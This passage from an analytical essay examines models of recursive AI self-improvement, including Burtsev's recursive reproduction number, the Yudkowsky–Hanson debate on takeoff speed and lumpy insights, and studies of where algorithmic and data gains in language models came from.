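Here b is the baseline pace of research, and f describes how much harder progress becomes as capability rises. The last term is AI's contribution to research. It depends on capability at an earlier time, t − τ, because an improvement takes time to pass through testing and training into the next system.

Four quantities determine what happens to a small gain:

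- **Recursive gain (a)** is how much an increase in AI capability could raise later research productivity.
- **Operational closure (χ)** is the share of that potential, between 0 and 1, that survives review, testing and training.
- **Hardening (σ)** is how quickly progress becomes more difficult as capability rises.
- **Delay (τ)** is the time before an improvement begins to help research.

Suppose that a new coding assistant could make later research 4% more productive, but that half of this is lost because people cannot check its work quickly enough. The same advance makes the next one 1% harder to find. The benefit is 2% and the cost 1%, so the ratio between them is 2. Burtsev calls this ratio the recursive reproduction number:

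R = χa / σ.

To find the threshold, Burtsev considers a developer that gets slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If v is the current speed of progress and ξ is the size of the head start, then

dξ/dt = −vσ ξ(t) + vχa ξ(t − τ).

The first term shrinks the head start, because being further ahead means facing harder problems. The second enlarges it, because the extra capability makes research more productive. The head start fades when R is below 1 and grows when R is above 1. The speed v multiplies both terms, so extra money, computing power or staff can accelerate progress without changing which term is larger.

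The delay limits the speed of growth above the threshold but does not move the threshold itself. However large v becomes, the head start's growth rate cannot exceed ln R / τ. With R at 1.5 and a delay of six months, the head start can double no faster than about every ten months. R is therefore similar to k in a chain reaction, and the delay corresponds to the generation time.

R also differs from k in that AI research still makes progress when R is below 1, whereas a pile with k below 1 settles at a low level of activity. If the baseline pace is constant and the delay is short, the equations imply that progress speeds up when R is above 1 and slows down when R is below 1. A growing research budget can hide this slowdown. Burtsev concludes that fast progress does not prove that R is above 1, and that R can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

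The model also allows for a limit, X, on what one approach to AI can achieve. As capability nears X, hardening increases without bound and R falls towards zero. But a new approach could raise X and start another period of acceleration.

Burtsev simulates several cases that differ only in recursive gain, all with a six-month delay. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI) halfway to the limit and superintelligence 80% of the way. The peak R values in the table follow from his formula.

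| Recursive gain (a) | Peak R | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

In the third case, R rises just above 1 and falls back below it well before AGI, but AGI still arrives 11 years sooner than it would with no feedback. R can therefore exceed 1 without producing anything that looks like an explosion. In the last case, R is still above 1 when the system reaches superintelligence, less than six months after AGI.

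Burtsev presents these as illustrations, not forecasts, and the dates depend heavily on his assumptions. Without feedback, superintelligence takes four times as long as AGI solely because of the limit he assumes, which leaves a lot of time for feedback to save. The 24-year figure comes from surveys in which experts put AGI at about 2050. Those experts presumably expected some help from AI in research, so the model may count part of that help twice.

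The threshold can also apply to a group of developers. Suppose each unit of progress at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 further units there and 0.5 at the other, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. Neither laboratory could sustain acceleration alone, but together they have an R of 1.2. For larger groups, Burtsev puts these figures in a matrix and calculates its spectral radius, the factor by which gains multiply as they circulate.

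In his simulations, an open group of developers takes 2.8 years to go from AGI to superintelligence, while secretive laboratories take 6.1 years despite greater research effort and shorter delays. This result depends on his assumption of strong sharing, so it cannot show that openness would be faster in practice. But it does show that k above 1 is compatible with Hanson's expectation of rapid growth spread across many projects, so k above 1 is not evidence that growth would be local.

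Burtsev treats the physical supply of computing power separately. In one example, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and the supply grows by about a quarter each year. If the supply when AGI arrives is eight times what AGI needs, it causes no delay, but if it is only twice as much, it slows the move to superintelligence. Here a shortage of hardware delays the use of new capabilities without changing R. Burtsev notes that more computing power could also raise R, either by making AI more useful to researchers or by helping more of its gains survive development. It could also shorten the delay, which would speed up growth above the threshold but leave R the same.

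Burtsev had no direct measurements of the recursive gain, the share that survives development or the rate of hardening. Economists' estimates of returns to research can inform part of this balance, but current AI tests mostly measure how well a model performs research tasks. To estimate R, researchers would need to know how much a better model raises the productivity of the work that produces its successor, how long that takes, and how much of the gain reaches other developers. They would also have to separate these effects from those of larger budgets and more computing power, because in Burtsev's model such increases can produce equally rapid progress with R below 1.

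## What does recursion add to ordinary reinvestment?

A chain reaction repeats the same step without improving it. In recursion, the results of one step improve whatever carries out the next. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursion, Magic*, introduced the idea with a program that speeds itself up, and within a week he had expressed it as a change of equation. An ordinary process has the form

y = f(t),

where the total output so far, y, depends only on how much time, t, has passed. Adding recursion gives

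dy/dt = f(y),

where dy/dt is the rate at which the total grows. The rate now depends on how much the process has already produced. If f is simple multiplication by m, the first equation gives a straight line, y = mt. The second becomes dy/dt = my, and its solution is the exponential y = e^(mt).

Yudkowsky used these equations to argue that past trends are a poor guide to a process that has gained a new feedback loop. He did not think that anyone could describe a self-improving AI by solving such equations.

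### From one bond to compound interest

*Sustained Strong Recursion*, another of Yudkowsky's posts from December 2008, describes a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. The friend buys one $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, spends the $500 as well, and claims to be using recursion because past earnings have raised present earnings. But the friend's total earnings over t years have only changed from $100,000 × t to $100,500 × t, which is still a straight line.

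Yudkowsky's test for a feedback loop was to imagine $10,000 falling out of the sky and ask whether a friend's earning power would rise as a result. It would not rise if the friend only held a single bond, or if the friend bought a $100 bond every year, because the windfall would not change that habit. In the second case, the friend's income would still rise by $5 each year at 5% interest, so rising income does not prove that there is a feedback loop. A friend who always invests half of any new money passes the test, and one who invests 0.1% of it barely passes.

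In the last version, the friend starts with $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest. The money then grows by 4% a year and reaches about $324,000 after 30 years. An extra $10,000 at the start would have added about $32,000 to the final amount.

By this definition, ordinary compound interest is already recursive. Whether a loop grows faster than compound interest depends on f, and Yudkowsky's other examples differ mainly in this respect.

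### A compiler that compiles itself

A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. An optimising compiler also makes the translated program faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, a programmer can run one on its own code.

The result is a faster compiler that makes the same changes to every program as before, so running it on itself again produces nothing new. Like the friend's single bond, it provides a one-time gain that doesn't contribute to later gains.

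Yudkowsky noted an exception. Some compilers might run out of time before they have tried every possible improvement, and a faster one would get further. Suppose that the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, and that the gain from each pass is proportional to the work done in it, which he admitted was unrealistic. The second pass does 1.2 times as much work, so the compiler ends up 1.2 × 20% = 24% faster than the original. The third gives 1.24 × 20% = 24.8%. The total gain, s, settles where

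s = 0.2 × (1 + s),

which is 25%. Each pass adds a fifth as much as the one before, so the multiplication factor k is 0.2.

The compiler feeds its output back into itself and still stalls, so continued improvement depends on the size of the return as well as on a closed loop. If the first pass had doubled the compiler's speed, every later pass would have added another 100 percentage points.

### Engineers who run on their own chips

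Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Yudkowsky used the name loosely for computing speed and assumed a doubling every 18 months. A commenter, Tim Tyler, had argued that Moore's law was already recursive because chip engineers use computers.

Yudkowsky applied a version of the windfall test by imagining that Intel's engineers had only computers from 1998, or had sealed computers from 2018 that they could use but not copy. He guessed that the doubling time would change by about a month in either case, because Intel probably spent far more on salaries and factories than on computing.

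He then imagined that the engineers, and everyone else in the economy, were emulations running on the chips they made. Faster chips would make them all think faster, and he assumed that robots would let them work faster too. Let s be the speed of the chips and y the amount of time the engineers have experienced. In suitable units, Moore's law says that s = e^y. The historical data fit this as well as they fit s = e^t, because people have always thought at the same speed. But engineers running on their own chips experience time at the speed of those chips, so

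dy/dt = e^y, with the solution y = −ln(C − t).

The value of y becomes infinite at time C, which depends on the starting point. This is easier to follow in a simplified version in which the engineers speed up only after each doubling.

| Doubling | Engineers' speed | Calendar time needed | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1× | 18 months | 18 months |
| 2nd | 2× | 9 months | 27 months |
| 3rd | 4× | 4.5 months | 31.5 months |
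| 6th | 32× | 17 days | 35.4 months |
| 10th | 512× | 26 hours | just under 36 months |
| 20th | 524,288× | 90 seconds | just under 36 months |

Each doubling takes the engineers 18 months of subjective time, but infinitely many doublings fit into three calendar years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces a similar example to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, whose 1985 version starts with a two-year doubling and reaches infinity after four years.

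No physical system could do this. For the twentieth doubling, the engineers would have to design new chips, build them and move onto them within 90 seconds. Yudkowsky himself wrote that known physics rules out infinite computation in a finite time. Ord adds that growth can reach infinity only if the time per cycle shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite period. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to two years. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. If cycles have any minimum length, growth cannot reach infinity, however much each cycle achieves.

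Growth can still be fast with such a minimum. Suppose a new generation of chips always takes at least a month to make. The first five doublings would go as before, and after that the speed would double every month, which is about a 4,000-fold increase each year. Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly follow this pattern, with growth accelerating as AI takes over research, settling into a fast exponential once the cycle can't get any shorter, and then levelling off.

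The example also shows that slow physical processes would still be obstacles. At 64 times human speed, the engineers would solve a problem that needed ten years of thought in about eight weeks, but a chemical reaction that takes eight weeks would still take eight weeks. Yudkowsky allowed for this by suggesting a different f, based on progress in sensors and robots, for cases where physical work limits the speed of progress.

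He called the scenario unrealistic and not even very interesting, because its minds are faster but not better. He remarked that a chimpanzee shares about 95% of its genetic material with humans but cannot do in a hundred years what a human does in ninety-five.

### A reply from a former Intel employee

Yudkowsky invited anyone at Intel to correct his guess about the engineers' computers. A former employee, whom others called Jed, did so in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, after having spent two years in the part of Intel that develops manufacturing processes. He wrote that more computing power did lead to faster progress, and that the relationship was probably "close to linear".

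He gave two examples. In the first, engineers simulated the physics of a chip to find and fix the slowest circuits, which limit its speed. A better simulation let them leave smaller safety margins, but the available computing power usually limited how good the simulation could be. In the second, a colleague wrote software for watching a working chip through an electron microscope, and used it to trace manufacturing faults that nobody had been able to diagnose. Jed added that Intel could not simply replace fast computers with large numbers of slow ones, because programs that run well on many processors are hard to write and even harder to change.

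Jed then estimated that with computers from ten years in the future, Intel could complete a chip design hundreds of times faster. But he assumed they would not speed up the manufacturing process, where much of the work consists of physical experiments. That process determines how many transistors fit on a chip, so on his estimate better computers might do little for Moore's law in the strict sense. If they sped up both design and manufacturing, the curve would become steeper, though he called this "a very big 'if'".

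Jed's account is one person's recollection, with few figures, but it is better evidence than Yudkowsky's guess. It also raises a problem for Yudkowsky's wider argument. Jed said that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex, because the harder designs used up the extra computing power. If Jed was right, chip design contained a strong feedback loop that ran at a steady pace for many years, which Yudkowsky thought would be very rare.

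### Why the mouse was not enough

Hanson's real-life example of tools that improve tools was Douglas Engelbart, whose team developed the computer mouse. Yudkowsky answered that "a computer mouse isn't recursive enough". A mouse makes a computer easier to use, but it doesn't improve the user's mind, which still has to come up with the next invention. Yudkowsky wrote that the outcome might have been very different if every click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

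Yudkowsky illustrated this with word processing. If Engelbart expected it to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into struggling with a typewriter, the real gain would be 2%. Most of the work of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments, which writers do with brain processes that they cannot observe and that software does not change. Yudkowsky thought the same was true of inventing better computers.

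A small team's gains shrink again because it gets most of its technology from other people. If the team makes only 1% of the advances it relies on, improving its own work by 50% speeds up its overall progress by 0.5%. Yudkowsky compared this to a pile in which only 1% of the uranium can take part in the chain reaction.

The percentages are invented, and Yudkowsky admitted that he was reading heavily between the lines of a single paper by Engelbart. Hanson asked whether he really believed that office workers with modern computers were only 10% more productive than those of the 1950s, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that what mattered was the part of the gain that went into making still better tools, not general office productivity. The distinction is fair, but he had no measurement of that part, and Jed's account suggests that it was large in chip design.

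Ord makes a similar point about today's AI agents. An agent consists of a trained model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model instructions and tools. An agent can redesign its scaffold in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from doing so to run out quickly if the model never changes.

### Hanson's objection to the word

Hanson thought Yudkowsky's limits on what counts as recursion were arbitrary. Many important innovations let people deliberately change something they had previously had to accept. Plant breeding, for instance, let farmers alter crops that their ancestors could only gather. These changes made it easier to improve everything else, but they very rarely changed the overall growth rate. Hanson asked, "Why aren't all these changes 'recursive'?" and why the word should be reserved for changes to the design of a mind.

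Yudkowsky replied that inventing farming is different from rewriting one's own source code, and that people need separate words for them before they can discuss whether the effects would be similar. That justifies using separate words, but it does not show that the effects would differ.

When the equations appeared, Hanson pointed out that "recursive" could mean either that growth accelerates or that factors form a loop in which each helps the next to grow. Nobody yet knows whether a self-improving AI would be recursive in the first sense. Being recursive in the second sense would not show that its growth accelerates, because some of these loops do not produce accelerating growth.

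Yudkowsky accepted neither definition. He said recursion was a difference between two versions of a system, not a property that a single system has or lacks. For Intel, the test was whether much better or worse computers would change the pace of progress "tremendously" or only by a small fraction. Hanson replied that he could not tell where the line between the two would fall in a realistic model.

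His criticism works against any yes-or-no definition. A sliding scale avoids the problem. Burtsev's recursive gain, for example, measures the percentage by which research would speed up if AI capability rose by a given amount. On such a scale the mouse would score low but not zero.

### The keyhole

The compiler soon stops improving, while the emulated engineers' progress accelerates without limit. Yudkowsky called the narrow range of outcomes between these two the "soft-takeoff keyhole", because gradual progress would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns.

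A simple family of equations provides a test:

dy/dt = y^a, starting from y = 1.

The exponent a sets how strongly past gains affect the rate of growth. With a = 0.5 the solution is y = (1 + t/2)². With a = 1 it is y = e^t, and with a = 2 it is y = 1/(1 − t).

| Time (t) | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 100 |
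| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | infinite |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | – |
| 100 | 2,601 | about 3 × 10⁴³ | – |

The last column agrees with a general result in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025). When a is greater than 1 and y starts at y₀, y reaches infinity at time y₀^(1−a) / (a − 1), which here equals 1.

Every value of a between 0 and 1 gives growth that neither stops nor explodes, so the keyhole is a single value, a = 1, only if "gradual" means exactly exponential. In the long run, y grows in proportion to t² when a is 0.5, t⁴ when a is 0.75 and t¹⁰ when a is 0.9. These are also examples of Hanson's loops that do not accelerate in percentage terms. Suppose a town grows because of its roads and the roads improve because of the town, each at a rate equal to the square root of the other. If both start at 1, both follow the a = 0.5 column. The first doubling takes about 0.8 units of time,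 while going from 100 to 200 takes about 8.

Yudkowsky recognised that folding a curve in on itself need not produce an explosion. He also wrote that the recursive version would be slower than the original if returns were less than proportional, but that is not true of these equations. A process with y = √t reaches 10 at t = 100, while the recursive version in the table reaches 2,601.

Values of a above 1 do produce an explosion, though y need not reach infinity. If the a = 2 equation runs in separate cycles, each adding the square of the current total, then y goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The growth is explosive, but every figure is finite. Ord also points to equations that grow faster than a = 1 but slower than any higher value of a. One example is dy/dt = y log y, whose solutions outgrow every ordinary exponential but remain finite at all times.

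The equations alone therefore do not show that gradual growth is unlikely. Showing that it is unlikely also requires a premise about which curves are likely, possibly one about speed. The wiki page *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff* quotes a comment in which Yudkowsky reduced his prediction to the claim that "the AI will not hit the human timescale keyhole". Progress might happen at any of an enormous range of speeds, and only a few of them would look gradual to people.

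AI research starts at a human pace because people do nearly all of it at first, so this argument is wrong to treat its speed as a random draw from that range. How long it stays near that pace depends on how strongly each gain speeds up the next, and so again on the shape of the curve.

### Evolution and science as evidence

Yudkowsky based the shape of the curve on his view that brains had improved steadily under natural selection and that knowledge had then grown exponentially. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Homo habilis*, and human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size. He concluded that better brain designs had not become harder to find, at least up to the human level. He could not see how an AI that combined the two processes and directed them at itself would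 improve at only a human pace.

An invented model shows how strong this argument is. Let K be knowledge and b the quality of thinking. To match his account of science, let dK/dt = bK, so that knowledge grows exponentially if b is fixed. To match his account of evolution, let b rise in proportion to the effort spent on improving it. Suppose the AI supplies that effort in proportion to the product of its knowledge and its quality of thinking, so that db/dt = bK. If K and b both start at 1, they stay equal, so dK/dt = K², which is the a = 2 case.

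The next table changes one or both of the historical premises. "Harder" means that doubling the quality of thinking makes the next gain eight times as hard to achieve.

| Growth of knowledge if thinking never improves | Better thinking gets harder to find? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | No | Infinite at t = 1 |
| Linear | No | Infinite at t = 1.6 |
| Exponential | Yes | Infinite at t = 3.0 |
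| Linear | Yes | Eventually grows roughly as t² |

Either premise is enough for an explosion in this model, so a critic who relies on diminishing returns has to doubt both. In the linear case, growth stops being explosive if each doubling of b makes the next gain more than twice as hard. The model also leaves out physical delays, such as slow experiments, which could prevent an explosion even if both premises were true.

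The premise about science is the weaker of the two. Human brains may have stayed the same in quality, but their number rose enormously. Yudkowsky mentioned this only as a possible factor, but it is essential in an influential 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, which Ord describes. In Jones's model, new ideas become harder to find, and technology keeps growing exponentially only because the population does too. A fixed number of people would make slower progress. Yudkowsky also added a postscript doubting whether it made sense to call the growth of knowledge exponential.

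The premise about evolution is harder to judge, because fossils preserve skull size but not the quality of thinking. Whether progress looks steady also depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly linearly while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. Nobody has a scale for brain designs that would settle whether evolution's progress is better described as linear or exponential.

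Yudkowsky acknowledged a small possibility that intelligent redesign would meet diminishing returns where natural selection had not. This possibility is worth taking seriously because a good designer would make the easy improvements first and be left with the hard ones, whereas natural selection came across improvements in whatever order mutations supplied them. But a designer could also make large changes that natural selection could never reach in small steps, which would counteract diminishing returns. The evolution of the human brain is some evidence against a ceiling below the human level, but it doesn't show how quickly the returns to deliberate redesign would fall.

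## Are deep insights few and large, or many and small?

How much deliberate redesign could improve an AI depends partly on which ideas about thinking people have not yet found. If a few deep ones remain, finding one could improve an AI at almost everything it does. If good thinking depends on thousands of small improvements, no single discovery would have that effect.

### One discovery, many problems

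Yudkowsky's main example of an insight in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* is calculus, which helped explain the orbits of the planets but is also useful for calculating how fast a cup of tea cools. He contrasts this with a parable about creatures that evolve the ability to add five to things, then the ability to add six to odd numbers, and so on, until special cases cover nearly every sum they meet. By then, a general ability to add would bring them no advantage.

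Suppose a researcher faces 100 problems that each take 10 units of effort. Solving them one at a time takes 1,000 units. An insight that takes 200 units to find, and reduces each problem to 1 unit, brings the total down to 300. If the researcher can put in 10 units a month, the first method solves one problem a month for 100 months. The second solves nothing for 20 months, then solves ten problems a month and finishes in month 30. An observer who didn't know about the search for the insight would see a sudden jump in output.

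The number of problems an insight applies to matters as much as the saving on each. This insight saves 9 units per problem, so it must apply to at least 23 problems to save as many units as it took to find.

In a cascade, each solution helps only with the problems next to it. The potters in the earlier example found new glazes near old ones, but they still had to test every recipe. Working out why some mixtures make good glazes would have been an insight, because they could then have calculated recipes instead of testing them. Yudkowsky described insight as understanding what is good about an idea, separately from any particular case.

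He thought natural selection had occasionally produced something similar. The ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, could make a far wider range of proteins than cells were using when it evolved, which made many later adaptations easier. But natural selection still had to search for each useful protein, whereas a strong human insight often gives the answer almost directly.

One insight can lead to another, but Yudkowsky noted that insights "don't quite cycle". Newton could not repeat the steps that led him to calculus and get a new calculus twice as powerful. In the worked example, the 100 problems take only 100 units in total after the first insight, so a second insight could save at most 100. If it also took 200 units to find, it would be worth finding only if it opened up new problems.

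### A theory of cities

Hanson accepted that some insights are very large. He suggested in a comment that their scope follows something like a power law, a distribution with many small values and a few large ones. This doesn't settle the argument, because power laws can be shallow or steep. The table ranks 1,000 hypothetical insights by value.

| Value of the nth insight, relative to the first | Share of all value from the first | Share from the first ten |
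|---|---|---|
| 1/√n | 2% | 8% |
| 1/n | 13% | 39% |
| 1/n² | 61% | 94% |

The rows differ in lumpiness, meaning how much of the progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. Hanson expected AI to resemble the first row, or perhaps the second, while Yudkowsky expected something closer to the third.

Hanson compared minds to cities in *Is the City-ularity Near?*, a 2010 post. According to one estimate, the land in and around New York City, which would fit into a square 52 miles across, was worth $28 trillion in 2006. Most of that value comes from how people there have organised themselves, and nobody fully understands how it works. Hanson imagined brilliant theorists who discover a deep theory of cities, design a perfect one, earn trillions from it and conquer the world. He thought nobody believed in this danger because making a city work well is a matter of getting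 a great many details right. He thought the same was true of minds, whose parts depend on each other much as a city's residents do.

In the 2011 debate at Jane Street, Robin Hanson asked the audience to imagine a new desert city with better roads, subways and pipes than New York, and predicted that few people would move there. Yudkowsky replied that intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a particular function. He also compared the brain's major systems to the heart, since the body has one heart and not a hundred small ones.

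Yudkowsky's evidence came mostly from biology. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, and he thought at least 90% of it was junk. Chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as humans, yet they cannot do science. He guessed that building a human-level AI would take about ten more insights as large as the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, and "probably not a hundred". He admitted that this estimate was largely intuitive. When Hanson objected that a machine in a basement would need a series of powerful insights to outcompete the world, Yudkowsky answered that one or two might be enough.

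The size of the genome is weaker evidence than it looks. A tenth of 750 megabytes is still equivalent to 75 million characters of text, enough for a very large number of details. A grown brain also contains decades of learning that its genes do not specify. Hanson thought this learned content explained the gap between humans and chimpanzees. In his view, language let humans pass on what they had learned, and culture brings little benefit until a species can support enough of it.

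After the debate, Hanson wrote that the key issue was "how chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking are. For a sudden local gain, he wrote, one team would have to find a powerful insight that human brains cannot use and build an AI around it. That AI would then have to find the next insight faster than all other research teams together, rebuild itself and continue. Hanson doubted that there were enough large insights for this. Research on innovation attributes most value to many small advances, and he thought AI's successes had come mainly from cheaper hardware and from combining many small contributions.

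In an earlier exchange, Yudkowsky had distinguished the question of whether compact insights into intelligence exist from the question of whether anyone is likely to find them soon. AI's slow progress before 2008 was evidence mainly about the second question.

### The exchange over AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Earlier versions had learned partly from human games and used two neural networks, one to suggest moves and one to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network, learned only by playing against itself, and surpassed the best human players after three days.

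Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and DeepMind got a better player by discarding all of it. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson had expected such knowledge to prevent rapid gains. DeepMind also pulled ahead without buying components from a market of specialised AI firms. In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. Yudkowsky said he would have lost money betting against such speed, and that the program had not even needed to improve itself.

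Hanson replied that computer science had long produced simple, general tools that outperform people at narrow tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. He saw AlphaGo Zero as a new tool of this kind and expected more. He argued that a system able to do most of the work in an economy would need a complicated combination of many tools, so finding one more gave little evidence about such a system. He later compared AlphaGo Zero to a large earthquake. Seismologists already expect occasional large earthquakes, so a single one should barely change their estimate of how often they happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

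AlphaGo Zero showed that a better design can make a large body of human knowledge unnecessary, at least where the rules are exact and practice games are very easy to generate. But Hanson's claim was about breadth, so a program that only plays Go doesn't test it.

Hanson proposed testing lumpiness without relying on single examples. If AI research is unusually lumpy, a few of its papers should collect an unusually large share of citations. He pointed to a finding that citations follow almost the same distribution in most fields after adjusting for each field's average, and he predicted that machine learning would not stand out. He later acknowledged a weakness in the test, which is that scientists might cite their field's most important papers equally heavily whether those papers were slightly or vastly better than the rest.

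### Whose predictions did better?

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review, compared the debate's testable predictions with later events. Its author thought Hanson had done slightly better overall. Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc, a project to build an AI by entering millions of facts by hand, which Hanson had considered promising. He was also right to expect AI before brain emulations. But he had said that a computer from 2008, or possibly 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's, whereas AI progress since 2012 had depended on enormous increases in computing power. The author also preferred Hanson's predictions about how easily AI projects could share their advances.

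The reviewer found the dispute over insights hard to judge because Hanson and Yudkowsky had not defined it clearly. Hanson looked right if the question is what kind of work produces progress, since OpenAI's chief executive had attributed GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 to hundreds of small changes. Yudkowsky looked right if "few insights" means that a simple design can handle many subjects. He has since said that GPT-3 was simpler and more general than even he had argued in the debate, but the reviewer searched the text and found no clear prediction of this.

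The role of human knowledge was also ambiguous. AlphaGo Zero needed none, but language models learn from a large fraction of everything people have written. One commenter credited Yudkowsky with expecting very general designs and Hanson with expecting large, expensive projects that sell to the public.

### Where the gains in language models came from

Measurements of software progress offer better evidence than a scorecard. In 2013, Grace studied several areas of computing, including chess programs and physics simulations, and found that algorithmic improvements "tend to be incremental". Hernandez and Brown quote this finding in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), along with her warning that the areas she studied may have progressed unusually fast.

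A team led by Anson Ho estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the changes responsible.

They began with ablation experiments, replacing one part at a time of a small modern language model with an older version and measuring how much more computing the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplied together, the separate gains would make a modern model 21.7 times as efficient as the pre-2017 design, but the measured figure was only 7.9, evidently because the effects of some improvements overlapped.

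The team then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. They compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The Transformer's advantage rose from about 8 times at a modest level of accuracy to 29 times at a higher one. Most other changes gave the same benefit at every size. The exception was Chinchilla scaling, a new rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training text. Most developers later switched to it from Kaplan scaling, which uses less text.

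Extending these trends to the computing budgets of 2023 gave a total gain of about 3,360 times.

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6× | 12% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. By this measure, two changes account for 88% of the progress the team could explain, close to the steepest row in the table of 1,000 insights. The remaining gap to Ho's estimate is a factor of about 6.5, and better training data or many small innovations may explain it.

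The result supports Yudkowsky on where the gains came from, but it also shows why a large insight need not cause a sudden jump. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 77-fold at the computing budgets of 2017 and several hundredfold at those of 2023, so much of its benefit came gradually, as companies bought more computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies this to automated research, concluding that if better algorithms help only at large scale, an AI that discovered much better ones would still have to wait for enough computing power to use them.

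A smooth trend can therefore come from a single old insight. Gundlach and colleagues imagine developers who train the same kind of model every year with more and more computing power. The models' algorithms seem to become about 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but they don't improve at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

These numbers come from experiments on models that are tiny by current standards, the largest having 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, objected in a 2026 review that the estimate extends the LSTM results to about 100,000 times as much computing power as the researchers tested. Gundlach's team found that the two large changes still explained most of the gain if the Transformer's scaling advantage was 25% larger or smaller than measured. That check covers errors in measuring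 the trend, but not the possibility that the trend changes in larger models. Counting insights is also somewhat arbitrary. For example, the Transformer partly recombined existing ideas, since its central mechanism, called attention, had already been used in earlier models.

### Better data

Epoch AI's review gives a second explanation for fast software progress, that much of it came from better training data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to text that they filter carefully or generate with other models. The review credits this argument to Millidge (2025), *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. The reviewer, who had worked on the 22,000-fold estimate, thinks that both explanations matter and that neither fully accounts for the numbers. For example, models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than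 scale does.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the contributions of data and model design. They took one published model design and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. Over that period, newer data made training 12 times as efficient and newer designs 3.7 times. The gains were mostly independent, so better data helped old designs about as much as new ones.

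This is consistent with Gundlach's result because the comparison starts in 2019 with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, and so leaves out the largest change in that study. Patel and Han also warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, and that many design improvements were valuable because they made very large training runs possible.

Improving data looks much more like Hanson's city, since developers write filters, remove duplicates and adjust the mixture of sources, and each step helps a little. Together, the studies suggest that AI progress is lumpy in architecture and much less so in data. If so, even a very good architectural insight would still leave much detailed work to do, though an AI might do it quickly.

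Some advances are closer to cascades than to insights, large or small. Millidge notes that training language models by trial and error began to work partly because the models had become good enough to succeed occasionally, which gave the training something to reward.

### Can machines supply the insights?

The number of large insights left matters less for recursion if only people can find them. In autumn 2026, AI systems produced strong evidence that they can find new ideas in mathematics.

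On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (Naru News, 2026) explains the problem using two similar formulas for a square table of numbers. If the rows are a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly, but the proofs show that no similarly short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent. Both proofs come with a formal version that a computer can check.

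张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that two AI companies released proofs of VP≠VNP about four hours apart, and that the proofs share some ideas but differ in key steps. Tom Gur, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, said that the work went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques, but that how widely it applied still needed study. Whether the proofs contain an insight in Yudkowsky's sense depends on how widely they apply, since an insight has to make many problems easier to solve, not just solve one hard problem.

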